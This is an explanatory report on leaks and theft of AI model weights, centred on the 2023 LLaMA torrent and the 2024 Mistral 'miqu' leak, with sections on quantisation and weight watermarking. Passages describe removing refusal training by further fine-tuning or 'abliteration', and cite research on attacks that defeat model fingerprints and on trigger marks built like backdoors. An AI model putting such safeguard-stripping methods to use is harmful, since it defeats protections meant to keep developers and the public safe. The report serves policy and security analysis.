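# Leaks and theft of AI model weights: how models become public without a decision to release them

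## What is a weight leak, and how does it differ from a release?

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model, given suitable hardware and software. Some developers post their weights for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. A developer that keeps its weights private may also promise, alone or with competitors, never to publish the weights of a model it considers too dangerous to release.

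A promise of that kind covers the developer's own conduct. The developer can keep it and still find the model on a public download site because somebody else put it there. This is a weight leak, and it has happened to strong models. In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. A week later the files were on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. RAND, a US research organisation, wrote in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a leading model had already leaked irretrievably, definitely once and, on a looser count, twice. The two cases are LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral that leaked in early 2024. Neither was a break-in at a laboratory that keeps its weights to itself, so neither shows how well such a laboratory's defences hold.

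### Why a copy works without the developer

RAND uses "weights" to mean all the parameters that a model learns from its training data. The developer first chooses the architecture, the layout of the calculations, and training then adjusts billions of numbers within it until the model performs well. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, defines weights as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. Weights are stored as files, and a copy does everything that the original does.

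Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while its 2024 estimate for running a finished model was less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Someone who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which RAND notes they might be able to infer from the structure of the weights. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time), treats access to the weights as functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself, without the cost of training. This is accurate for using the model, but the holder of a copy does not get the training data or the experience that would help to build the next one.

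Someone who runs a copy of a model on a private machine escapes the developer's supervision, because they send no requests to anyone. When a customer uses a closed model, the request goes to servers that the developer controls or supervises. Filters there can inspect the request and the answer, logs can record both, and staff can shut down the account. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), reports that Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, and that it banned and reported accounts. It could do this partly because the models run on a system that it oversees. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a provider can also add watermarks and content credentials, which identify AI-generated content, as its servers produce the output,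 whereas a model on the user's own machine can run without them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that the host of a closed model can install a fix for all users at once, while people who have downloaded a model may never adopt the update.

Some safeguards are part of the weights and are copied with them, chiefly the training that teaches a model to refuse certain requests. Anyone with the weights can undo that training by training the model further on examples of compliance, or by abliteration, a technique that removes the model's tendency to refuse. CBS News found more than 8,000 models listed under the search term "abliterated" on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models.

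### Release, restricted sharing, leak and theft

An open-weight release is a developer's deliberate publication of a model's weights for anyone to download. The developer need not publish anything else. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines an open model by the wide availability of its weights and does not require the training data or code. Weights offered under a licence still count as released. Meta (2024) asks people who want its Llama 3.1 405B model to share contact details and accept a licence agreement, but it does not select them individually. A licence can deter people who fear a lawsuit, but it does not physically stop others from breaking its terms.

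Restricted sharing means that the developer gives the weights to chosen researchers, customers or partners on condition that they do not pass them on. Meta did this with LLaMA in 2023, deciding on access case by case. Sharing weights this way adds custodians and insiders. A custodian is any organisation that holds a copy of the weights or can reach them in usable form, including the developer and any cloud company that runs the model for it. An insider is a person with legitimate access, who may work for the developer, a contractor, a cloud host or a customer. *BloombergGPT* (2023) explains that Bloomberg considered selective access for its finance language model but kept the model private, because selective access does not guarantee against leaks and access to the weights might also give access to the company's training data.

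A leak happens when a model's weights become public without the developer deciding to release them, regardless of who made them public. Theft is taking a copy of the weights without authority, whether by an outsider or an insider, and the copy may stay private. The same incident can be both a leak and a theft, but either can happen without the other.

| | No leak | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| **No theft** | Meta's official release of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 | LLaMA in 2023, if whoever posted the files held them with Meta's permission |
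| **Theft** | An intruder copies a closed model and keeps it (hypothetical) | An intruder copies a closed model and posts it for download (hypothetical) |

The bottom row is hypothetical because the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented instance of weight theft as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a thief who keeps the copy has good reason to stay quiet and the victim may not know.

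A leak and a release both make a model's weights publicly available, so they have much the same effect for the public. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that once the weights of a trainable open-source model leak, the public in effect has the trained model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary at the point where weights become publicly available, because people can then copy, modify, host and redistribute the model without the developer being able to see or influence what they do.

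A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can filter dangerous material out of the training data, test how the model behaves after hostile retraining, and cancel the release if the results are bad. A developer that never meant to publish may have relied on safeguards on its servers instead. Bengio and colleagues therefore warn that stolen closed weights would pose risks similar to those of open models, potentially without any of the mitigations. Closed models are also more capable on average. For both reasons, a leak can do more damage than a release would have.

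### Hard cases

Whether someone has stolen a model's weights depends on what they had permission to do. A researcher who receives the files under a licence that forbids passing them on, and posts them anyway, has leaked them but not stolen them, because the researcher was allowed to hold a copy. An engineer at a cloud company who is allowed to run the model but not to take the files commits insider theft by copying them to a private drive, even if the public never sees them. RAND points out that most uses of a model do not require free access to the full weights, so a developer can let many people run a model while allowing very few to hold a copy.

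If a thief steals a model's weights but keeps the copy private, the weights have not leaked. The theft may still be worse than a leak. *Certified Safe* identifies the most worrying possibility as a well-resourced actor stealing a highly capable model from an American firm, a scenario that does not require publication. The theft could also lead to a leak later. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that an adversary that obtains weights could remove the safeguards and redistribute the modified model at scale, and the developer would have no control over the timing.

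Source code is the human-readable instructions from which software is built. If a developer's code gets out but its weights do not, outsiders still don't have the weights. According to RAND, they would also need, among other things, the computing power, training data and algorithmic improvements that went into the original. But Seger and colleagues note that outsiders who can train a model of the same design may arrive at different weights that perform as well as the original or better. A code leak can therefore lower the cost of building a substitute, and may eventually lead to a public model of equal strength even if the developer's own weights never get out.

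Unauthorised use through the normal interface does not leak the weights. A person who logs in with somebody else's password, or gets a closed model to answer requests it would normally refuse, receives answers but no copy of the model. The developer still runs the model and can close the account. RAND therefore treats misuse of legitimate interfaces separately from protecting weights.

If a developer publishes a model, regrets it and takes the files down, the model was still released. People may go on trading copies for years against the developer's wishes, but those copies follow from its decision to make the weights public. An employee who makes a private folder public by mistake, however, has leaked the weights, even though no outsider took them.

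Llama 3.1 405B may have leaked a day before its official release, which Meta dates to 23 July 2024. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, a newsletter issue published on the 23rd, reported that almost 820 GB of files had allegedly appeared on Hugging Face the day before and that people could then download them by way of 4chan. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* also says the model "was reportedly leaked to the public before its open release", citing VentureBeat's *Meta unleashes its most powerful AI model, Llama 3.1, with 405B parameters*. These accounts are not firm evidence, but if they are correct, this was a leak, because Meta had decided to publish on the 23rd and not before. GenAI360 introduced the episode "on the theme of accidents", but whether it was also a theft depends on who uploaded the files and with what authority.

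This case doesn't belong alongside LLaMA in a tally of harm, because the public got the weights only about a day early. But Meta lost the option to change its mind. If a last-minute test had turned up a dangerous capability, the company could have cancelled the release, and the files would still have been public.

Distillation, or training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, is not a leak or theft of weights, because the existing model's weights are not copied and the new model has different ones. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also distinguishes replicating a model through its query interface from removing its weights, although RAND includes "mimicry" in its scope alongside theft and copying.

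### Why one public copy is enough

A restraint commitment is a developer's promise, made alone or in an agreement, not to publish certain weights. Bloomberg withheld its model without making such a commitment, so it could have reversed the decision later without breaking a promise. A holdout is an actor that does not join a restraint commitment or does not keep it. Holdout risk is the chance that at least one actor's weights become public even though the others withhold theirs.

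An agreement not to release model weights can fail because a developer refuses to sign it, or signs and then publishes its weights anyway. It can also fail because of a leak. If a developer keeps its promise but its weights leak, the public ends up with the model just as it would have if the developer had broken its word. Holdout risk therefore includes leaks from developers that meant to comply, and some of it would remain even if every developer in the world signed and honoured the agreement.

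A single leak matters so much because nobody can undo it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove files, and the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* considers this a sufficient barrier for many casual users looking for an easy way to cause harm. A motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. File size offers little protection after a leak, since the *Report* notes that a model such as Llama 3.1 405B fits on a USB stick. Seger and colleagues expected leaks to be frequent because weight files were usually smaller than 256 GB and easy to share without a trace. RAND is more hopeful about preventing leaks of the largest models, which run to terabytes, because it assumes that their size makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. Both views can hold if size helps a developer guard the files but does little to stop them spreading after a leak.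 Once a model is public, RAND sees no further value in securing particular copies of it.

If one company's model leaks, people who obtain it can use its capabilities even if five other companies choose to keep models of similar strength private. A person who wants a certain capability needs only one model that has it.

A leak fully undoes other developers' restraint only if the leaked model is about as capable as the ones they hold back. Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks, so closed developers' restraint was protecting a lead of some months, which a leak of a leading closed model would eliminate at once. The effect also depends on the user's resources. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes the misuse risk of the largest open-weight models as concentrated among well-resourced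 actors, because serving and adapting such models takes expertise and infrastructure that most people lack. One public copy is enough to give a state or a well-funded group the capabilities other developers withheld, but an individual with a laptop may have to wait for someone to produce a smaller version.

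## How did Meta's LLaMA weights reach the public in 2023?

Meta sent LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on 4chan. The leaked copy appears to have come from Meta's own download service, through a link the company had sent to an approved applicant, so nobody needed to break into Meta's systems.

### Who could have the weights

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. The models have 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023) and are usually called 7B, 13B and so on. Meta openly shared the code for running them but offered the weights only under a noncommercial research licence, which it said would prevent misuse. It would decide case by case on applications from academics, industry laboratories, and people in government and civil society.

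Meta's staff had disagreed about whether to release the model. The New York Times (2023), citing five people familiar with the discussions, reported that the model's developers in Paris asked to publish it and the legal and policy teams pushed back, fearing that malicious users would get a powerful tool and that Meta would take the blame. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had long argued that publishing would attract outside developers who would improve Meta's technology faster, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had told him in private that he agreed. Approving researchers one at a time looks like a compromise between these positions. According to the newspaper, Meta released the model to 4,000 outside researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests for access.

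Meta's claims about the models' performance help explain the demand for them. *LLaMA*, the accompanying paper, reported that the 13B model beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on most benchmarks, and that the 65B model was level with the best existing models, such as DeepMind's Chinchilla. These were Meta's own comparisons, and benchmark scores often translate poorly to everyday use. But if the comparisons were even roughly right, a model of GPT-3's quality could run on a single data-centre chip that anyone could rent for a few dollars an hour.

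### The torrent

The files spread by torrent, a method in which people download pieces of a file from one another, so no central host can withdraw it. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*, a user called "llamanon" posted the torrent in a chatbot thread on 4chan's technology board at about 9:45 pm Indian time on Thursday, 2 March. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates the post to 3 March, and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* says Friday, which is the same day. Time zones don't explain the difference, because 9:45 pm in India was still Thursday morning in New York. Only the magazine gives an hour and a username, so the post was probably made on 2 March, with most people hearing about it the next day.

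Reports also differ on what the torrent contained. Analytics India Magazine mentions only the 7B and 65B models, but a file list that shawwn published in *llama-dl*, a download page from that weekend, includes all four sizes, 235 GB in total. (The files label the 33B model "30B".) To test his copies, shawwn loaded them into a torrent program. It began sharing them at once, which it would do only if they matched the torrent's contents, so the torrent in circulation by 4 March held the complete family. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, told The Verge that he had compared the leaked version with the one Meta distributed and that they matched.

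Somebody then submitted a joke pull request, or proposed change, to Meta's project on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Its title was "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". 80 Level's *Meta's AI Language Model LLaMA Gets Leaked* describes it as an attempt to replace the Google application form with the torrent, and attributes it to the leaker. A second pull request offered another torrent with an alternate set of weights.

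The best account of where the files came from is by Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn and made the *llama-dl* page. The Verge asked him on 6 March whether he had got LLaMA from 4chan, and he answered that he had downloaded it from Facebook. He had started with the torrent, but it was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived. One of them contained a working download link, which he believed Meta had sent to the leaker. He downloaded the weights from it at 220 MB per second and was experimenting with LLaMA within about half an hour.

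Presser announced the link publicly, and Meta shut it off within two hours. He spent the next 90 minutes copying the files to Cloudflare, a hosting company whose storage service charges nothing for downloads, and then pointed his script at the new copy. He assumed that thousands of people had used it.

By this account, Meta checked people before sending them a link, but the link then worked for anyone who had it. Presser thought that Meta had generated a separate link for each recipient and could find the leaker by comparing the one in the torrent with its records. Analytics India Magazine likewise reported that the leaker had left a unique identifier in the files. But a match would only have shown who received the link, and that person might have passed it to somebody else. Meta has not publicly named anyone, and the leaker's identity does not appear to have become public.

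Presser also doubted that the leaker worked for Meta, since the company was sending links to outsiders. If he was right, the weights were leaked by or through someone Meta had given access, rather than stolen.

### Meta's response

Meta neither confirmed nor denied the leak. It refused to answer The Verge's questions about where the files had come from, and in a statement to Vice (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*) it conceded only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". The company said its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. It told The Register (*LLaMA drama as Meta's mega language model leaks*, 2023) that it would keep sharing LLaMA with selected researchers.

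Meta also tried to get copies taken down. Hugging Face staff member osanseviero told users in *Legal issue(s)* that Meta had requested the removal of a hosted copy as an unauthorised distribution, and the site's chief executive warned people against uploading the weights. On 20 March a contractor acting for Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice against Presser's *llama-dl* page. In the notice, Meta (2023) named one repository and said that most copies of it infringed in the same way, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

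That figure overstates what the takedown achieved. The repository contained only a short script and a page of instructions for getting the weights, so taking it down did not remove the weights themselves. More than two weeks had passed since the first post, and copies of the page survived on other sites. Meta's requests could not remove the torrent or the copies people already had.

The takedowns and the licence mostly constrained people who cared about obeying them. In April, new users of llama.cpp, a popular program for running LLaMA, were still being told to request access from Meta, according to Justine (2023), a contributor to the program. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, had already warned CyberScoop that LLaMA was "in the worst place of all", because most of the public still had little access while every malicious actor who looked for it could have it. Stella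 Biderman, who directed the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, worried about the effect on honest researchers, telling The Verge that companies would be less willing to share their technology if people ignored the terms.

### What people built with it

LLaMA was of little use to ordinary users at first. It continued whatever text it received, and Meta had not trained it to hold a conversation. Biderman expected its computing demands to be the main constraint, since most people did not own hardware that could run the largest version. Early users also complained about the quality of the output. Presser traced much of this to the settings in Meta's sample code, which let the model repeat itself endlessly, and he published better settings.

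Within days, people could run LLaMA on cheaper hardware, mainly through quantisation, which shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. According to a later version of shawwn's *llama-dl* page, one user reported running the 65B model on a single rented chip for $1.50 an hour. The programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp to run LLaMA on a MacBook with four bits per weight, and said that he had "hacked" it together in an evening. Simon Willison, in *Running LLaMA 7B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro with llama.cpp*, found that using four bits per weight reduced the 7B model from about 13.5 GB in the torrent to 4 GB.

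Progress was then quick, and Willison, a developer who blogs about language models, listed several days of it in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. He recorded the 7B model running on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny low-cost computer, at ten seconds per token. Someone published a simple installer on 12 March, and the model was running on a phone by the 13th.

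Also on 13 March, researchers at Stanford University released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that was better at following instructions. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, trained the 7B model further on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. In their preliminary tests it behaved much like OpenAI's commercial model text-davinci-003, and they estimated that reproducing Alpaca would cost under $600. The developer Eric Wang soon did similar training within hours on one consumer graphics card. He used low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small set of changes to add to them. According to a chronology reproduced in Manson's *LLaMA Timeline*, this method was legally attractive because people could share the small file of changes without sharing Meta's weights.

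### What depended on the leak

Not all of this depended on the leak, although accounts of the period often suggest it did. Meta had invited academics to apply for access, so Stanford could have trained Alpaca without the torrent. The Alpaca team also treated Meta's licence as binding, and banned commercial use partly because Alpaca inherited that licence (Stanford CRFM, 2023).

Quantisation, which shrinks the model, did not need stolen or leaked files either. Any of the approved researchers could have worked out how to do it and published the software, because llama.cpp does not contain Meta's weights.

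The leak mattered more for the size of the audience. Without the torrent, a program that runs LLaMA on a laptop would have been useful only to a few thousand licensed researchers. With it, hobbyists could try each new tool on the day it came out, report faults and build the next one. An internal Google memo, which SemiAnalysis published as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* in May 2023, said that the leak had given the open-source community its "first really capable foundation model" and that "a tremendous outpouring of innovation" followed. The memo is one employee's argument that Google was falling behind, so he had reason to dramatize the episode, but the dates support his account of how quickly the innovation followed.

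The leak may have given hobbyists a lead of only a few months. Christopher Manning, then director of Stanford's AI laboratory, said in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat to open-source* that withholding LLaMA would have made little difference to the spread of such models. By June 2023 a research institute backed by the United Arab Emirates government had published Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model that he considered better. His argument is fair for LLaMA, which was not the strongest model of its day, but it would be weaker for a leaked model that no open developer was close to matching.

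Predictions of harm also varied. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, responding to such warnings in general, said there seemed to be no documented cases of the predicted wave of malicious use. They said this in the week of the leak, which was too early to know whether LLaMA itself would cause such harm.

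### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, three months after the leak, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led the Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Zuckerberg. They called the leak regrettable but predictable and said that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread widely (U.S. Senate, 2023). They complained that the company appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of this risk. They also criticised the model for writing, on request, a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and begs for money, which ChatGPT refused to do.

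The senators accepted that outsiders with the full model can do research and find faults in ways that a closed system does not readily allow, and they did not condemn openness itself. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, what safeguards it had put in place against public spread, and whether it had considered letting researchers query the model on Meta's servers instead. Keeping the model on Meta's servers would have closed off the route the leaker used, but researchers would have lost the ability to examine the model's internals.

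Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but he reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science at a company meeting that week. Advocates of open-source software treated the senators' letter as a threat. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute think tank, thought such pressure from senators could push companies away from open models without any new law.

### Was Meta holding the model back?

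The case can be read as a failure of restraint. Meta set conditions, somebody broke them within about a week, and the company could not undo the damage. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak shows secure AI deployment is more of a pipe dream* draws roughly this conclusion and suggests that people who think responsible deployment has already failed may have a good case. Meta was also somewhat selective, if the New York Times's figures are right, because 4,000 researchers are a small fraction of 100,000 requests.

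The other interpretation is that Meta barely held the weights back. In its announcement, Meta said it was "publicly releasing" LLaMA, and Zuckerberg had warmed to open publication before the launch. The company sent complete copies to thousands of people, any one of whom could leak them. The Decoder also mentions Reddit comments from people who said Meta had approved their access with little questioning.

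The second reading fits the evidence better. The Reddit comments are anonymous, and the 4,000 may include people whom Meta approved after the torrent appeared. Even so, Meta relied on every recipient to keep a promise and had no technical means of stopping one who didn't. The leak is therefore good evidence that a licence and an application form will not keep weights private among thousands of holders. It is much weaker evidence about a company that never lets the files leave its own servers. Meta had also not made a restraint commitment, so the leak did not test whether such a commitment can hold.

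### From LLaMA to open release

Meta soon stopped trying to limit who could have its models. On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter, it released Llama 2 in partnership with Microsoft, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, under a licence that allowed most commercial use. An article reposted as *Llama 2 AI is O/S .. 'because Zuck has balls'* put downloads at 30 million by late September. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

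The leak may have helped bring about this change by showing Meta how much outside developers could do with its models in a few weeks. But LeCun had won Zuckerberg over before LLaMA came out, so Meta might have published Llama 2 anyway. Some of the tools that hobbyists wrote for the leaked model have lasted. The company behind llama.cpp joined Hugging Face in 2026 (Willison, 2026), and the program now runs many models besides Meta's.

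Meta still publishes the weights of some of its models. In August 2026 it released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer, according to the Hindustan Times article *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*.

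## How did a Mistral model reach the public in 2024?

Around 28 January 2024, someone using the name "Miqu Dev" uploaded a language model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face without saying who had made it. Three days later Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and that a customer's employee had leaked it. Mistral had given copies of the weights to outsiders, as Meta had with LLaMA, so the leak didn't require a break-in.

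### Three days of guessing

VentureBeat reported that an anonymous user, possibly the uploader, posted a link to the files on 4chan on the day of the upload. On the model's page, *miqu 70b*, miqudev described it as the first in a "potential series" and listed its prompt format as Mistral's. A prompt format is the set of markers that a chat model expects around a user's message. The format was only weak evidence that the model came from Mistral, because anyone can train a model to expect Mistral's markers.

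Users in a Hugging Face thread argued over what they had downloaded. Some thought it was a merge, a model made by combining the weights of existing ones. Others suspected an imitation trained on the output of Mistral Medium, a closed model that Mistral was selling. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JP Morgan, asked on LinkedIn whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized".

Nexesenex, in *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat*, looked for technical clues and began testing the files within about a day. One setting, which affects how a model tracks word positions, was set to 1,000,000, whereas Llama 2 models usually have 10,000. Nexesenex knew of only one group of Llama 2 relatives with the higher value, Meta's CodeLlama models for programming. But the 70B CodeLlama came out after miqu and did much worse in the same tests. It answered 35% of 299 school science questions correctly, against 56%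 for miqu.

The models' answers were better evidence. Perplexity, an AI search company, let people query Mistral Medium on its website, so users could ask it and miqu the same questions. Dataconomy (2024) reproduces a 30 January post by the X user Teortaxes, who had become certain that they were the same model. Teortaxes argued that a prankster might have prepared a model for standard puzzles but would not have made it phrase its answers identically in Russian. Training on Mistral Medium's output could also produce similar wording, so the match did not rule out an imitation, but it did show that miqu had some close connection with Mistral.

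Mensch confirmed the leak on 31 January, writing on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had "distributed quite openly". The model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, had finished on the day Mistral released its 7B model. *Safety in Numbers* (Midha and Mensch, 2023) dates that release to September 2023, so miqu was about four months old. Mensch did not say whether it was an early version of Mistral Medium, but Nexesenex called it "Mistral Medium Alpha", and the matching answers make that plausible.

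Mistral gave at least some early customers the model files. A company may want the files so that it can keep its data on its own machines. The sharing was restricted, and the employee who leaked the model was an insider. Whether the leak was also a theft depends on whether the employee had permission to hold a copy.

### How a 140 GB model became a 41 GB file

The leaked version was small because it was quantised, meaning each weight was stored with fewer bits. Full-precision models commonly use 16 bits per weight, so a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB. At five bits per weight it would take up about 44 GB, and at four bits 35 GB.

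The saving comes from rounding. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the software divides the weights into small blocks, records a scale for each block, and stores each weight as the nearest of 16 steps on that scale. The rounding errors are small enough that the model's answers are usually much the same.

miqudev, in *miqu-1-70b*, offered three files of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 GB. The two larger ones carry the labels q4 and q5, for four and five bits, but their sizes work out at about 4.8 and 5.7 bits per weight. They are larger than the simple calculation suggests because they also contain the scales and keep some of the more sensitive weights at higher precision.

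This made miqu usable at home, because the 41 GB file fits on two high-end consumer graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each, whereas a 140 GB model needs several data-centre chips. Nexesenex soon made smaller versions for machines with 36, 24 and 16 GB of graphics memory. The smallest ones lost quality. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, a three-bit version scored 88%, while an early version for 16 GB cards scored 78%.

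Rounding also discards information. 152334H converted the q5 file back to a 16-bit format as *miqu-1-70b-sf*, and people in the Hugging Face thread wondered how anyone could add precision to a compressed model. Another user explained that the conversion restored no detail but made the weights easier to train further. Hugging Face's page for the converted copy lists 25 further-trained models and 50 merges built on it, although 152334H had attached a licence that forbade merging to weights that belonged to somebody else.

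The leaker, miqudev, may have held back a better copy of the model than the one released. Nexesenex thought miqudev had probably made the smallest file from a 16-bit original. Mensch described the leaked version as quantised, and other users supposed that miqudev never had more than compressed files.

### Scores at the time

Enthusiasts tested miqu on their own machines and posted the results within days. The X user N8 Programs claimed that the q4 version scored 83.5 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, ahead of every model except GPT-4 (TechBriefly, 2024). Another user, quoted by Second State (2024), placed miqu just behind Mistral Medium on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and reported a score of about 61% on the HumanEval programming problems. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, miqu matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's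 strongest open model, in most of the first tests.

These results deserve some caution. TechBriefly also describes a small trial in which miqu correctly answered 17 of 18 questions from German data-protection exams and Mixtral answered all 18. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, 152334H measured 74%, while Nexesenex measured between 47% and 50% for versions compressed to two or three bits per weight. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in the testing software, since Nexesenex's less compressed copies did little better than the smallest one.

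The scores are now only of historical interest. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the converted copy averaged 76.6% on the original tests and 28.8% on the harder set that the site adopted later. But in January 2024, miqu was among the best models that a person could run at home, and it had become public without its owner's consent.

### What a watermark in the weights can prove

A watermark in weights is a hidden mark that lets the owner recognise a copy of the model. It differs from the watermarks that providers add to a model's output. Researchers often call a mark in the weights a fingerprint, especially when it identifies one particular copy. Mensch did not explain what kind of watermark Mistral had used.

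In one method, the developer uses a secret key to pick many thousands of weights and raises or lowers each one slightly in a pattern that only the key reveals. To check a suspect copy, the developer looks for the pattern in those weights. Rounding may erase some of the changes, but the pattern can still stand out when the developer adds up the evidence from all the chosen weights.

The other common method changes the model's behaviour by training it to give a fixed, odd reply to a secret question, called a trigger. The owner can then test a model by asking it the question through a website, without having its files. If an unrelated model would give the expected reply one time in a hundred, its chance of passing ten independent triggers is one in 100 billion billion. To convince a court or another company, the owner also needs a record showing that it chose the triggers beforehand, because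 it could otherwise search for strange replies afterwards and present them as its mark.

Marks can also help to trace a leak if each recipient's copy has a different combination of them. Six yes-or-no marks give 64 combinations, enough to distinguish 50 customers. But a match only identifies the customer who was issued the copy, not whether an employee, a contractor or an intruder on the customer's network posted it. The download link in the LLaMA torrent had the same limit. Mensch blamed an employee of a particular customer, but he did not say whether Mistral had used the watermark to trace the leak.

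A watermark cannot stop anyone from copying, running or retraining a model. It might deter a customer who knows about it and fears being caught from leaking the model, but once the files are public, finding the leaker does not remove them.

### How well marks survive

People who download a model often change it, and a useful mark has to survive the changes. They may fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples), prune it (delete less important parts), quantise it, or merge it with another model. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists all four as tests that a fingerprint should pass and says that researchers have traditionally relied most on the fine-tuning test.

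The better watermarks survive ordinary compression. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) tested one in single-user and multi-user versions. Detection stayed near 100% after the researchers disabled a tenth of a model's neurons, and it still worked after they reduced the weights' precision from 16 bits to eight or four.

*EmbTracker* (2026) comes closer to the situation of a developer with several early customers. It is designed to trace a leaked model to one client in federated training, where several clients each hold a copy of a shared model and train it on their private data. When simulated malicious clients trained their copies further, the mark became slightly harder to verify in some tests. The mark survived quantisation and moderate pruning.

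Fingerprints differ in which changes to a model they survive. *CTCC* (2025) compared several after fine-tuning on sets of 6,000 to 52,000 examples, the largest of which was the Alpaca data that Stanford had used to fine-tune LLaMA. One of them, ProFlingo, was fairly stable under fine-tuning and merging but weak under pruning. *EverTracer* (2025) found that another, HashChain, held up fairly evenly under four kinds of pruning. Developers cannot know in advance how people will change a leaked model, so a fingerprint that fails one of these tests may be lost in some copies.

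Most of these tests imitate people who want a smaller or more specialised model, and many come from researchers proposing a new mark of their own. A mark is harder to defend against someone trying to remove it. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), another survey, recommends testing trigger marks against techniques for removing backdoors, because a hidden trigger and reply are built in much the same way as a malicious backdoor. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery, Contente and colleagues designed attacks that completely bypassed ten recent fingerprinting schemes while leaving the models highly useful.

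Watermarks are more useful against careless leakers than careful ones. The over-enthusiastic employee in Mensch's account may not have known that the copy had a watermark. For the leak to be traced, the mark also only had to survive in the files the employee posted, so later changes by other users did not matter. A professional thief would assume the copy was marked and try to remove the mark before publishing it.

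### How Mistral treated the upload

Mensch's activity page, Hugging Face's *Arthur Mensch*, shows that he opened a pull request titled "Might consider attribution" in the Hugging Face repository. It suggested, half-jokingly, that the uploader credit Mistral. According to VentureBeat and The Decoder, he did not ask for the model's removal, and The Decoder saw no sign that the company planned to.

In the replies to *Might consider attribution*, users praised Mistral's good humour, and many begged for the full-precision weights, reasoning that the company had nothing left to protect. One angry commenter objected that this was a stolen early-access model, which Mistral might have had good reasons not to release, and that the others were treating the company's generosity as an entitlement.

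The only formal request for removal in the repository's discussions came from a user, who asked Hugging Face in a report titled *Ethical issue(s)* to take the model down out of respect for Mistral and to avoid a bad precedent. Others replied that they would upload it again or share it by torrent. Removing the model would probably have achieved as little as Meta's takedowns had, and it would have lost Mistral some goodwill among the developers who used its open models.

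The files stayed up, and the repository still listed all three about a year after the leak. The uploader's account was still active on 4 February, when it closed another user's pull request, *455*. Featherless, a commercial model host, offers the converted version on its page *152334H/miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024). Tolerating the copies did not license them, and Mistral's joke gave nobody the right to build a business on the model, although it may have made people less worried about trying.

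### Did Mistral leak the model itself?

Before Mensch's post, some users suspected that Mistral had staged the leak, since an unexplained upload resembled the company's earlier releases. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* reported that Mistral had introduced its first model by posting a bare torrent link on social media, and according to The Decoder, Mixtral also appeared first as a torrent. The leak also brought publicity, and Mensch told people in his explanation to "stay tuned" for better models.

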